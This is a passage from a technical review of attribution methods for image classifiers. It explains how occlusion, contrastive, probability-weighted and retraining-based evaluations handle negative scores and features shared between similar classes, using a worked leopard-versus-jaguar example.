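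Changing the replacement can even reverse the sign of a benchmark result. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests heat maps for a detector of AI-generated product photographs by hiding the regions each map ranks highest and comparing the drop in the detector's logit with the drop for a random map. On an early version of the detector, changing the replacement from blur to the mean colour reversed the sign of the advantage over random for a family of maps.

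The detector has a single logit, so competition between classes in a softmax cannot explain the reversal. But some of the reversal may be noise, because this version of the detector misclassified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map had shown an advantage over a random one on it. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on their better detector.

Some networks allow features to be removed without replacement, as when patches are left out of a vision transformer. Feng and colleagues do something similar with eye scans. Their network encodes each patch and averages the results, so they drop one patch from the average. However, the encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, so the other patches' encodings may still contain information from the dropped patch.

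Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs instead. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fitted so that predictions for covered inputs match the model's predictions for the intact ones. MCal consistently reduced missingness bias across medical images, text and tables, whereas changing the replacement value had inconsistent results.

If the same W and b apply to both runs, b cancels and the logit effects ξ become Wξ. Sridhar and colleagues get better results with separate corrections for different amounts of covering, but then b no longer cancels and can change a score's sign by itself. MCal is also trained to restore the original prediction, so it may remove some of the real effect of losing a feature. Reporting corrected scores alongside the original ones is safer than replacing the originals.

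### Duplicates and interactions

Covering one feature at a time measures its effect while everything else is still visible. Suppose either of the leopard's ears is enough for the model to recognise a leopard, but each ear adds separately to jaguar's logit:

| Covered | Logits | Score | Contrast with jaguar | Contrast with sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ear | (2.9, 1.5, 0) | −0.063 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
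| Both ears | (0.5, 1, 0) | +0.398 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Each ear has a negative score and mixed contrasts, so the first two steps of the procedure would classify it as evidence shared with jaguar, like the fur. Covering both ears at once shows that together they are the model's main evidence for leopard over jaguar.

Contrasts are also the right scale for detecting such interactions. If the ears acted independently on the logits, the jaguar contrast for the pair would be the sum of the contrasts for each ear, −0.8, but it is +1.5.

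Two features can also have negative scores because they match each other. Cai and colleagues use the function (x₁ − x₂)² to show how integrated gradients can miss an interaction, since the method gives both features a score of 0 when they equal 1 and the reference values are 0. Occlusion instead gives each feature a score of −1, because the output is 0 for the intact input and 1 if either feature alone is set to 0. Setting both to 0 restores the match, so the pair scores 0. The negative scores come from breaking the match, and neither feature lowers the output by itself.

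Realistic replacements make duplicate features harder to detect. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a missing feature without considering the rest of the input and averaging over the values that are plausible given the rest. The two methods give the same result only when the features are independent. If a tool filled in a hidden ear to match the visible one, it would draw the ear again, and the score would be close to zero.

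Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, because 196 patches form 19,110 pairs. Symmetrical parts, repeated textures and neighbouring patches are sensible places to start. Larger patches cover neighbouring duplicates together, which may be one reason the maps of Ancona and colleagues were concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. A large patch can also combine features with opposite effects, so comparing sizes is better than relying on the largest.

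### When hiding inputs improves accuracy

In one experiment, hiding part of the input made a model more accurate, though raising a model's confidence this way need not do so. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the gradient of the loss and replaced the lowest-ranked 10% with the dataset's mean value. Accuracy on ten digits rose from 99.03% to 99.6%, which removed more than half of the errors.

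The signs of the gradients were essential. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient alone gave 99.0%, and replacing random pixels gave 98.4%. The replacement value also mattered. In a version with only the digits 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues replaced all but two of the 784 pixels. The model got 99.5% right when they used the mean, but only 78.7% when they used the lowest value in the input. Using the highest value reversed the pattern, and hiding the lowest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy instead.

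Covering the blue parts of a heat map does not necessarily improve a classifier. The pixels here were chosen using the loss, which depends on the true label, so the choice contains information about the right answer. That probably explains why two pixels could be enough when two random pixels gave only 55%. An ordinary occlusion map instead explains the class that the model predicts, so covering a patch with a negative score raises confidence in that class whether the prediction is right or wrong.

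### How common sign flips are

None of these studies counts how many negative occlusion scores are sign flips. All the examples Cai and colleagues display have negative scores on the object, but a few examples cannot give a rate, and these examples do not distinguish weak positive contributors from features that lower the target's logit. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about their own maps, which they selected from correctly classified cases and informative scans.

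Counting negative scores would not be enough to find the cause either. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that one attribution method's scores for GPT-2's raw logit added up to a negative number in 99.5% of examples. The cause was the logit's arbitrary offset, not competition between words.

A proper count would need little beyond the logits that occlusion already produces. With 196 patches, each image takes 197 runs. For each patch with a negative score, one could record whether the feature raised the target's logit relative to the average class, then repeat the test with a different kind of replacement to exclude cases like C. Flips are probably more common among similar classes, such as ImageNet's dog breeds, than among unrelated ones, and one could check this with the same data.

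## Attribution methods that subtract the rival classes

Several attribution methods compute a feature's contribution to each class's logit, then subtract the rivals' contributions from the target's. A feature that helps a rival more than the target, such as the spotted fur, can then get a negative score even though these methods don't compute probabilities.

Most of these methods run the model once and pass a score or a gradient backwards from the output to the image, without covering any of it. This is much faster than running the model again for every patch. To compare the methods on the running example, suppose each one assigns the fur the logit effects measured by occlusion, which are +0.5 for leopard, +1.5 for jaguar and 0 for sofa. This assumption would hold exactly if the logits were linear in the strength of the fur. In a deep network the assigned values would differ, but the subtraction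 would work the same way.

### Subtracting the average class

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as an image of zeros. The inputs' contributions add up to the change in the output.

They explain logits to avoid the saturation described earlier, which leaves redundant features with too little credit.

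However, a neuron that adds the same amount to every logit would get credit for raising the target's logit, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore adjust the last layer before computing contributions. If w_c is a neuron's weight for class c, they replace it with

w_c − (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_C) / C

This shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, and a neuron with equal weights for all classes now contributes zero.

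The fur's contribution to leopard becomes 0.5 − 0.667 = −0.167, the same as the class-average score in the earlier table of outputs. The correction also has the same weakness as that score, because sofa counts as much as jaguar, and in a model with a thousand classes it could have almost no effect.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp began by showing that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards through the network, gave almost identical maps for different classes in one photograph, even when they explained ten randomly chosen classes together. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for both classes highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same whichever class they explain.

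Contrastive LRP makes two maps and subtracts the second from the first. For the first, it passes the target class's logit back to the pixels, as in standard LRP. For the second, it divides the same amount equally among all the other classes and passes that back to the pixels.

In the running example, the fur supplies 0.5 of leopard's logit of 3, so it gets 0.5 in the leopard map. In the map for the rival classes, jaguar and sofa each start with 1.5. The fur supplies three quarters of jaguar's logit, so it gets three quarters of jaguar's 1.5, or 1.125, and nothing from sofa. The difference is 0.5 − 1.125 = −0.625. Contrastive LRP sets negative differences to zero, so the fur would disappear from the map, and a user could not tell it from background that affects no class.

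Gu and colleagues also propose a version that ignores the rivals. It makes the second map by reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer, which collects evidence against leopard rather than evidence for jaguar. Their propagation rule for that layer passes scores only along positive weights, so the fur would score zero in the second map and keep its +0.5. The two versions therefore score the fur differently, even though they performed similarly in experiments.

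In one experiment on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Gu and colleagues covered a patch of 9 × 9 pixels at the highest point of each map and recorded the drop in the correct class's activation. With AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for ordinary LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. With VGG16, the gain was small, from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391, and an older method, Guided Backpropagation, did better at 0.448. The test covers only the highest point, so it does not measure regions that favour a rival. Gu and colleagues concede that their maps for similar classes are still similar, which seriously limits their use for telling leopards from jaguars.

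### Weighting rivals by their probability

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang) compares three ways of subtracting the rival classes. Let φ_c be a feature's contribution to the logit of class c under the chosen attribution method, and let t be the target class.

- Mean contrast is φ_t minus the plain average of φ over the rivals.
- Max contrast is φ_t minus φ for the rival with the highest logit.
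- Weighted contrast is φ_t − Σ_r α_r φ_r, where α_r is rival r's share of the non-target probability for the intact input.

With the fur visible, jaguar has 88% of the non-leopard probability and sofa has 12%. The weighted contrast is therefore 0.5 − 0.88 × 1.5 − 0.12 × 0 = −0.82. The table shows the fur's score under each formula when we explain each class in turn.

| Score for the fur | Explaining leopard | Explaining jaguar | Explaining sofa |
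|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | −0.25 | +1.25 | −1.00 |
| Max contrast | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| Weighted contrast | −0.82 | +1.02 | −0.77 |

Mean contrast looks reasonable with three classes but has little effect with many. Wang and Wang found that it hardly changed the map for a model that distinguishes 200 bird species. The method subtracts the average contribution to the 199 rival classes, which is small because many of those contributions cancel.

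Max contrast always gives opposite maps for the two most probable classes, as it does here for leopard and jaguar, and leaves out every other class. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the model gave groove-billed ani a probability of 0.484, fish crow 0.251 and shiny cowbird 0.182. The bird's head supported both the ani and the cowbird, but it supported the cowbird more. The weighted map for the ani showed this, but the max-contrast map did not, because it compared the ani only with the crow.

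In another of Wang and Wang's examples, which closely resembles the fur example, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Most of the bird's features counted towards both species, but more towards the fulmar. Wang and Wang made an albatross map from the logit with Grad-CAM and blurred the regions it marked as negative. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but instead lowered it to below 0.05. When they blurred the regions that the weighted map marked as negative, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835.

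As shown earlier, the gradient of the target's probability is p_t(1 − p_t) times the weighted contrast, which is the gradient of the target's logit minus the weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients. For the fur, this gives 0.705 × 0.295 × (−0.82) = −0.171, the same gradient as before.

The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is the same for every pixel, so it changes the map's overall scale but not its pattern or signs. Wang and Wang prove the equivalence for several gradient methods, including Grad-CAM without its final step of setting negative values to zero. Existing software can do this in one pass, without computing and combining a map for each class, if the user explains the probability instead of the logit. Explaining the log-odds gives the weighted contrast exactly, without the factor that makes maps of confident predictions fade.

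The equivalence holds for a gradient at a single input. Integrated gradients behaves differently when applied to the probability, because both the factor and the rivals' weights change along the integration path.

Like the gradient, weighted contrast can disagree with occlusion. In the finely balanced case from earlier, the weighted contrast is −0.25 but the occlusion score is +0.0007.

### Testing the weighted maps again

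In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments. They fine-tuned VGG-16, an image classifier, on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For the main comparison, they used only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1.

They made one map from the logit and one from the probability, kept only the regions marked as positive for a class, and blurred the rest. Both versions changed the same number of pixels. They then measured the class's relative probability, which counts only the two leading classes:

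relative probability of class 1 = exp(z_1) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)]

This would be 0.731 for the intact leopard photograph. The table gives their averages for three methods that use the network's last convolutional layer. Linear approximation multiplies each activation in that layer by its gradient. Grad-CAM does the same after averaging the gradients over the image. XGrad-CAM is a variant that gives more weight to gradients where activations are large.

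| Method | Top class, intact | Logit map | Weighted map | Second class, intact | Logit map | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.847 | 0.288 | 0.504 | 0.785 |

The 0.695 figure comes from keeping only the regions that linear approximation had marked as supporting the top class's logit. With only those regions left, the top class did slightly worse against the runner-up than in the intact photograph. We would expect this if many of the regions supported both classes but supported the runner-up more.

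The drop also appeared when Eriksson and colleagues replaced the other regions with zeros (0.663) or the mean colour (0.676). But it did not appear with Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM using blur, and in Wang and Wang's original experiment the logit version of linear approximation raised the figure from 0.710 to 0.753. The advantage of the weighted maps is therefore much better supported than the claim that logit maps highlight the wrong regions.

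Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected" because the weighted method explains the class probability and the experiments evaluate it using that same probability. They also see the work as more explanatory than new, since the original Grad-CAM paper had already mentioned explaining probabilities.

The experiment is not entirely circular, because the maps come from gradients, which describe very small changes, while the experiment blurs large parts of the picture. The weighted maps could have failed, as the finely balanced case shows. The results suggest that weighted maps usually predict how a large change affects the comparison between the leading classes. They do not show that weighted maps are better for other purposes, and Wang and Wang found that maps of the logit located the object better.

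The weighted map's advantage almost vanished when one class dominated. On images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the average relative probability of the top class was 0.985. Keeping only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. The weighted map still did better when Eriksson and colleagues kept only the negative regions, lowering the average to 0.351, compared with 0.442 for the logit map.

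High confidence alone cannot explain this. The weights do not depend on the target's logit, so if leopard's logit were 7 instead of 3, the fur's weighted contrast would still be −0.82. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when no rival stands out, the remaining probability is spread over classes whose contributions cancel. They also found that gradients for a dominant class were about three to four times as large as those for the other classes, so subtracting the others had less effect. A very confident prediction with a single plausible rival could still have many features like the fur, but a cut-off based on the second class's probability cannot identify such cases.

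In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used each pixel's score to change it slightly in the direction expected to help the target class. Changes based on the weighted and max-contrast maps raised the target class's probability and the model's accuracy, while changes based on the logit and mean-contrast maps mainly raised the class's logit. To repeat this experiment, they had to correct an equation in the original paper and triple the published limit on pixel changes. Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used this larger limit.

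The method worked less well on vision transformers, which mix information from distant patches. Most of the Grad-CAM maps that Eriksson and colleagues made for one of these models had no clear relation to the picture. A method that traces the network's attention back to the input worked better.

### Keeping the rivals separate

A single weighted score doesn't show which rival made it negative. A feature that raised leopard's logit by 0.5 and both rivals' logits by 1.32 would have the same weighted contrast as the fur, −0.82, but it would favour both rivals over leopard, whereas the fur favours leopard over sofa.

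*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* introduces ContrastiveCAMs, which keep this information by making one map for each rival class. They build on HiResCAM, which multiplies the activations in the last convolutional layer by their gradients, as linear approximation does. If the classifier ends in a linear layer without bias terms, the values in a class's HiResCAM add up to its logit. Subtracting the rival's map from the target's therefore gives a map whose values add up to the difference between their logits.

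In the leopard-against-jaguar map, the fur would contribute −1 and the rest of the picture +2, for a total of 1. In the leopard-against-sofa map, the fur would contribute +0.5 and the rest +2.5, for a total of 3. These totals are enough to recover the model's confidence:

p_leopard = 1 / [1 + exp(−1) + exp(−3)] = 0.705

Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's HiResCAM leaves the differences between classes unchanged, so shift invariance is no longer a problem. A location with a value of zero in all of the target's contrastive maps adds nothing to the target's probability. However, these locations are in the network's last convolutional layer, and each draws on a wide area of the photograph. Covering the fur could change the values at several of them, so a contrastive map need not match an occlusion map.

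The disadvantage is the number of maps. A model with a thousand classes needs 999 for every target, one for each rival. The paper also defines an average of a target's maps, but this compares the target with the average class again, which gives the fur a score of −0.167. The probability also can't be recovered from the average alone. A related method, DiffGradCAM, also subtracts the average map but starts from Grad-CAM, whose values do not generally add up to the logit, so its connection to the model's prediction is less clear.

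The paper uses ContrastiveCAMs mainly for training, to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds. It penalises background values in the maps that compare the correct class with each rival. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, this raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%, while an older method called GALS, which guides a model's Grad-CAM maps, lowered it to 73.8%. The paper suggests that older methods perform poorly because a network can change its ordinary maps without changing its predictions. The evidence for this is weak, because GALS did slightly better than ordinary training when the maps had higher resolution. ContrastiveCAMs work only for convolutional networks.

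In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by grouping classes the model tends to confuse. They run the model on its training images, list the most probable classes for each one, and group classes that often appear in the same lists. To explain a new image, they first compare the groups and then compare the classes within each group.

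For a photograph of musical instruments, the method put cello and violin in one group, and banjo, acoustic guitar and electric guitar in another. The maps first separated the parts of the picture that corresponded to each group. Within the cello and violin group, the bottom of the instrument's body favoured cello and the middle of the strings favoured violin.

In the running example, leopard and jaguar would probably form a group. Xie and colleagues define a group's logit as the logarithm of the sum of its members' exponentiated logits. The fur raises this logit from 2.63 to 3.31 and leaves sofa's unchanged, so it supports "leopard or jaguar" over sofa by 0.69. Within the group, it supports jaguar over leopard by 1. These two numbers describe the fur well, but the method sets negative values to zero, so the fur would be blank in the leopard map, and a user would have to look at the jaguar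 map to find out why.

In *Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues describe a feature's effect as a single probability distribution over the classes, which keeps all the comparisons between classes together. To add a feature's effect to the current prediction, they multiply the two distributions class by class and rescale the results to sum to 1. A feature with a uniform distribution leaves the prediction unchanged.

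The fur's distribution is the softmax of its logit effects: 0.231 for leopard, 0.629 for jaguar and 0.140 for sofa. Multiplying these values by the probabilities for the photograph with the fur covered (0.821, 0.111 and 0.067) and rescaling gives the probabilities for the intact photograph (0.705, 0.259 and 0.035). The log ratio of any two of the fur's values is the pairwise contrast between those classes. For leopard and jaguar, it is ln(0.231 / 0.629) = −1.

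A Shapley composition averages such effects over all the orders in which the features could be added. Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only measure with three standard Shapley-value properties, adapted to distributions. One is that the features' effects combine to give exactly the change from the average prediction to the actual one.

With three classes, we can draw each effect as an arrow on a flat surface. If the classes are leopard, jaguar and sofa in that order, the coordinates of a distribution are

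x = (1/√2) ln(p_1 / p_2) and y = √(2/3) ln(√(p_1 p_2) / p_3)

The fur's arrow is (−0.71, +0.82). The negative x coordinate means the fur favours jaguar over leopard, and the positive y coordinate means it favours the two cats over sofa. The arrow's length, 1.08, is an unsigned measure of the effect's strength.

Noé and colleagues also measure how far an arrow points towards a particular class. For the fur and the leopard class, this measure is −0.20, which is the class-average score of −0.167 multiplied by a constant. Reducing the arrow to one number per class therefore gives improbable classes too much weight again.

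The arrows work well for small problems. In a model that identifies iris species, petal length pushed one prediction strongly towards versicolor but barely towards or away from virginica. Four classes need a three-dimensional picture, and more than four need several partial views or bar charts. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and the current algorithm assumes the features are independent. Noé and colleagues tested the method only on small examples, one of which reduced images of digits to six features.

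### Training another output layer

Another approach is to train a classifier whose logits are easier to interpret. With sigmoid outputs, the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each class, so adding the same amount to every logit does change the outputs. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for such outputs, penalises a feature that raises the logits of classes not in the picture.

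*How to Probe* tests this on pretrained networks with frozen features. It compares linear probes trained with softmax cross-entropy to linear probes trained with binary cross-entropy. For each test, it arranges pictures of different classes in a grid, computes an attribution map for one class, and measures how much of the map's positive score falls on the picture of that class.

| Pretrained network | Softmax probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
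|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

These figures are for LRP maps on ResNet-50 networks. Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies the input by its gradient improved consistently only on a type of network designed to be interpretable. On the same grid test, the two equivalent softmax probes described earlier scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

Better localisation on a grid of unrelated objects is useful, but it does not directly test shared features. A map can put all its positive score on the leopard's picture without showing whether the fur distinguishes leopards from jaguars.

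A sigmoid output also measures something different from a softmax output. Suppose spotted fur appears in 60% of leopard photographs, 90% of jaguar photographs and 1% of photographs of each of 998 other classes. If all classes are equally common, the fur is about 55 times as common in leopard photographs as in the rest, so it is strong evidence for a detector that separates leopards from everything else. But the fur is only two thirds as common among leopards as among jaguars, so it lowers the odds of leopard when the choice is between leopard and jaguar. A positive score for the fur in the sigmoid detector and a negative score in the softmax classifier would therefore both be reasonable.

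The new probe can make predictions and also provide the maps that explain them, usually with little loss of accuracy. On three vision transformers, switching to binary cross-entropy changed accuracy by −0.4, +0.4 and −1.2 percentage points.

Oh and Noh instead keep the original softmax layer to predict the class and add a sigmoid layer to make the map for that class. They copy the classifier's final layers, train the copy on yes-or-no labels and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This avoids the sign collapse described earlier, but the map no longer comes from the layer that made the prediction.

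One test multiplied each picture by its map, darkening the regions with low scores, and measured how far the score for the predicted class dropped. On a dataset of car models, using the sigmoid layer reduced the average drop for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 from 56.1% to 10.0%. But with the original class activation map method (CAM), the drop increased from 31.5% to 43.6%.

The results for locating objects in ImageNet photographs were also mixed. With Grad-CAM, the share of images that the model both classified and located correctly rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% on ResNet-50. With CAM on ResNet-50, it rose from 47.7% to 49.4% when Oh and Noh set the sigmoid layer's negative weights to zero, but fell to 39.8% when they kept those weights. The version that located objects best therefore discards the information needed to identify evidence against a class.

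The maps can also change a great deal while the softmax predictions stay the same. In the standard version for ImageNet, Oh and Noh give positive examples 999 times the weight of negative ones, because each image belongs to only one of 1,000 classes. When they weighted both equally and kept the softmax layer frozen, the localisation figure for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell from 44.7% to 9.3%.

The sigmoid map can still help locate the object, and it may show what information the shared features contain. But it cannot explain why the softmax layer gave leopard a probability of 0.705. If we changed that layer's jaguar weights so that the fur no longer lowered confidence in leopard, the sigmoid map would stay the same as long as the model still predicted leopard.

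## Ranking and removing features when some scores are negative

Researchers often test an attribution map by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's performance drops. The usual order runs from the most positive score to the most negative, so parts of the object with negative scores are the last to go. Suppose the leopard photograph consists of four patches, with invented scores for all but the fur:

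| Patch | Occlusion score | Order of removal, highest score first | Order of removal, largest magnitude first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | +0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | +0.010 | 2 | 3 |
| Sky | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Spotted fur | −0.116 | 4 | 2 |

Removing three of the four patches in the first order leaves only the spotted fur. This matches the scores, because the fur lowers the model's confidence in leopard, but the fur is also one of the most recognisable parts of the animal.

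This doesn't necessarily matter as long as the model stays the same. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, removes regions of ImageNet photographs, either most-attributed first or least-attributed first, and tracks a fixed classifier's accuracy. If the least-attributed regions were removed first, the fur would go first and confidence in leopard would rise, as a good map should predict. It becomes a problem when someone trains a new model on the remaining pixels.

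### Removing the top features and retraining

A new model is needed because a classifier trained on intact photographs can fail on heavily altered ones, whichever pixels are missing. When Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018), accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

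In their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), they compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They judge a map to be better if the new network has lower accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat the training five times for each setting.

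"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which puts the uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

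On real photographs from ImageNet, deleting the pixels that several popular methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. With 90% of pixels removed, new networks reached 66.8% accuracy when plain gradients chose the pixels, 68.2% for integrated gradients and 70.4% for Guided Backpropagation, compared with 63.5% for random removal.

### Secondary evidence

Cai and colleagues argue that the problem comes largely from the order of removal. Features with large negative scores are often highly relevant to the task, but they remain when the highest-scored features are removed first. They call the resulting distortion the Sign issue. It is broader than a sign flip because it covers every negatively scored feature, including those that lower the target's logit.

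Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To formally count as secondary evidence, the shared features described earlier must also be less informative about the target class than some other set of features, called the primary evidence. Spotted fur could be secondary evidence for leopard and primary evidence for jaguar.

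Each photograph's scores explain the class the model predicts for it. In a leopard photograph, the fur scores −0.116 and is kept. In a jaguar photograph, it would probably have a positive score and be removed early. Fur therefore points to leopard in the altered dataset, although it pointed more strongly to jaguar in the original photographs. Cai and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that removing features in this order increases the information that secondary evidence carries about the target class.

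Suppose three classes are equally common, and spotted fur is visible in 80% of leopard photographs, all jaguar photographs and no sofa photographs. Knowing whether fur is visible gives 0.064 of the 0.918 bits needed to be certain whether a photograph shows a leopard, and 0.324 bits about whether it shows a jaguar. If removal deletes the fur from every jaguar photograph but no leopard photograph, the information about leopard rises to 0.596 bits.

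The proof assumes this kind of perfect removal. It also replaces part of the exact expression with a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when few photographs lose the feature. In the example, a third of them lose it.

The approximation can hide cases where removal reduces a feature's information instead of increasing it. If fur were visible in only 5% of leopard photographs instead of 80%, deleting it from the jaguar photographs would reduce its information about leopard from 0.172 bits to 0.027. The absence of fur originally ruled out jaguar, and the deletion destroys that clue. Under perfect removal, the information is certain to increase if the feature is at least as common in the target class as in all the other photographs combined. Features of the object that are shared with one or two similar classes will usually meet this condition, so the mechanism is sound even though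 the theorem is too general.

Cai and colleagues relate the theorem to a problem with two classes that Lundberg and colleagues had called information swapping. An earlier version of that work, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), avoids mixing the signs by running separate tests for positive and negative scores.

### Three remedies

The simplest change is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues write this version as |ROAR|. In the four-patch photograph, the fur would then rank second, after the face.

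They prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, a test they call KEAR ("keep and retrain"). In this test, higher accuracy means a better ranking. A map does well on ROAR only if it highlights everything in the picture that a new network could learn from, including clues the original model never used. To do well on KEAR, a map only needs to rank useful features at the top.

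The third change, KAFT ("keep and fine-tune"), reduces computation by continuing to train the original network on a sample of altered images instead of training a new one from scratch. KAFT-C updates only the last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also stays closer to the model under study, since the layers that extract features from the image do not change.

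### What happened at 90% removal

Cai and colleagues compared the tests on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (both photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained a different type of network on each. They computed the scores with three methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image) and integrated gradients. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five repetitions.

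| Dataset (accuracy on intact images) | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.0) | Remove top 90% (ROAR) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Keep top 10% (KEAR) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.4) | Remove top 90% (ROAR) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep top 10% (KEAR) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 (80.9) | Remove top 90% (ROAR) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
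| STL10 | Keep top 10% (KEAR) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Both tests keep 10% of the pixels, so the rows differ only in whether those are the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. On MNIST, the pixels that integrated gradients ranked lowest gave 97.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for those it ranked highest. Under ROAR, the 97.0% counts as a severe failure. But the lowest-ranked pixels include the negatively scored strokes described earlier, such as the 1 inside a 7, and a network can learn a lot from those.

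Integrated gradients ranks first on all three datasets under KEAR, but under ROAR it ranges from best of the three methods on STL10 to worst on MNIST. Cai and colleagues take this consistency as evidence for KEAR, because they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win. Their argument is partly circular, since they judge the test by whether it confirms a belief about the methods. Integrated gradients also has an advantage here, because it computes scores using the same reference value that replaces the removed pixels.

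For future work, Cai and colleagues suggest a check that does not need such an assumption. If a method assigns signs correctly, its top-ranked pixels should support the model's decisions more directly than its bottom-ranked ones, so accuracy should be higher under KEAR than under ROAR. In the table, integrated gradients passes on all three datasets, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass on MNIST but fail on CIFAR-10 and STL10.

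The failure of plain gradients makes sense because their sign has a different meaning. It shows whether brightening a pixel would raise confidence. A dark spot that strongly supports leopard can have a negative gradient, because brightening the spot would erase it. Secondary evidence may therefore explain less of the poor ROAR results for plain gradients than for integrated gradients.

### Ranking by magnitude

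The evidence for ranking by magnitude is more mixed. In one example with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues report that |ROAR| lowered accuracy to 6% below the accuracy under random removal, as a good attribution map should. Their full tables cover only the version that removes pixels by magnitude and retrains the last layer.

In this version, removing the 90% of pixels chosen by integrated gradients left accuracy at 11.4% on MNIST, against 32.9% for random removal, a clear success. The figures were 13.2% and 15.3% on STL10, and 19.7% and 19.1% on CIFAR-10, where the map did no better than random removal. Accuracy is already so low by this point that a good map has little room to lower it further.

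Earlier results from Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the best order also depends on how much one removes. In their digit experiment, which involved no retraining, removing the top 10% of pixels did more damage when they were ranked by signed score (58.5% accuracy) than by magnitude (69.3%). At 50%, ranking by magnitude did more damage (25.2%, versus 41.6% for signed scores). This is probably because the signed order removes the most helpful pixels first, then weak ones, while strongly negative pixels stay in place.

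Ranking by magnitude does not solve the problem of duplicate features either. Duplicates can score near zero, survive removal and give a retrained network all the information it needs to predict the class. Retraining only the last layer reduces this risk, because the earlier layers cannot learn to extract features they did not extract before.

### Larger networks

Cai and colleagues ran the two last-layer tests on ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained Swin-T, which is a vision transformer. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing pixels by magnitude. A larger area means the method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels more clearly.

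| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Smoothed integrated gradients adds noise along the path from the reference image.

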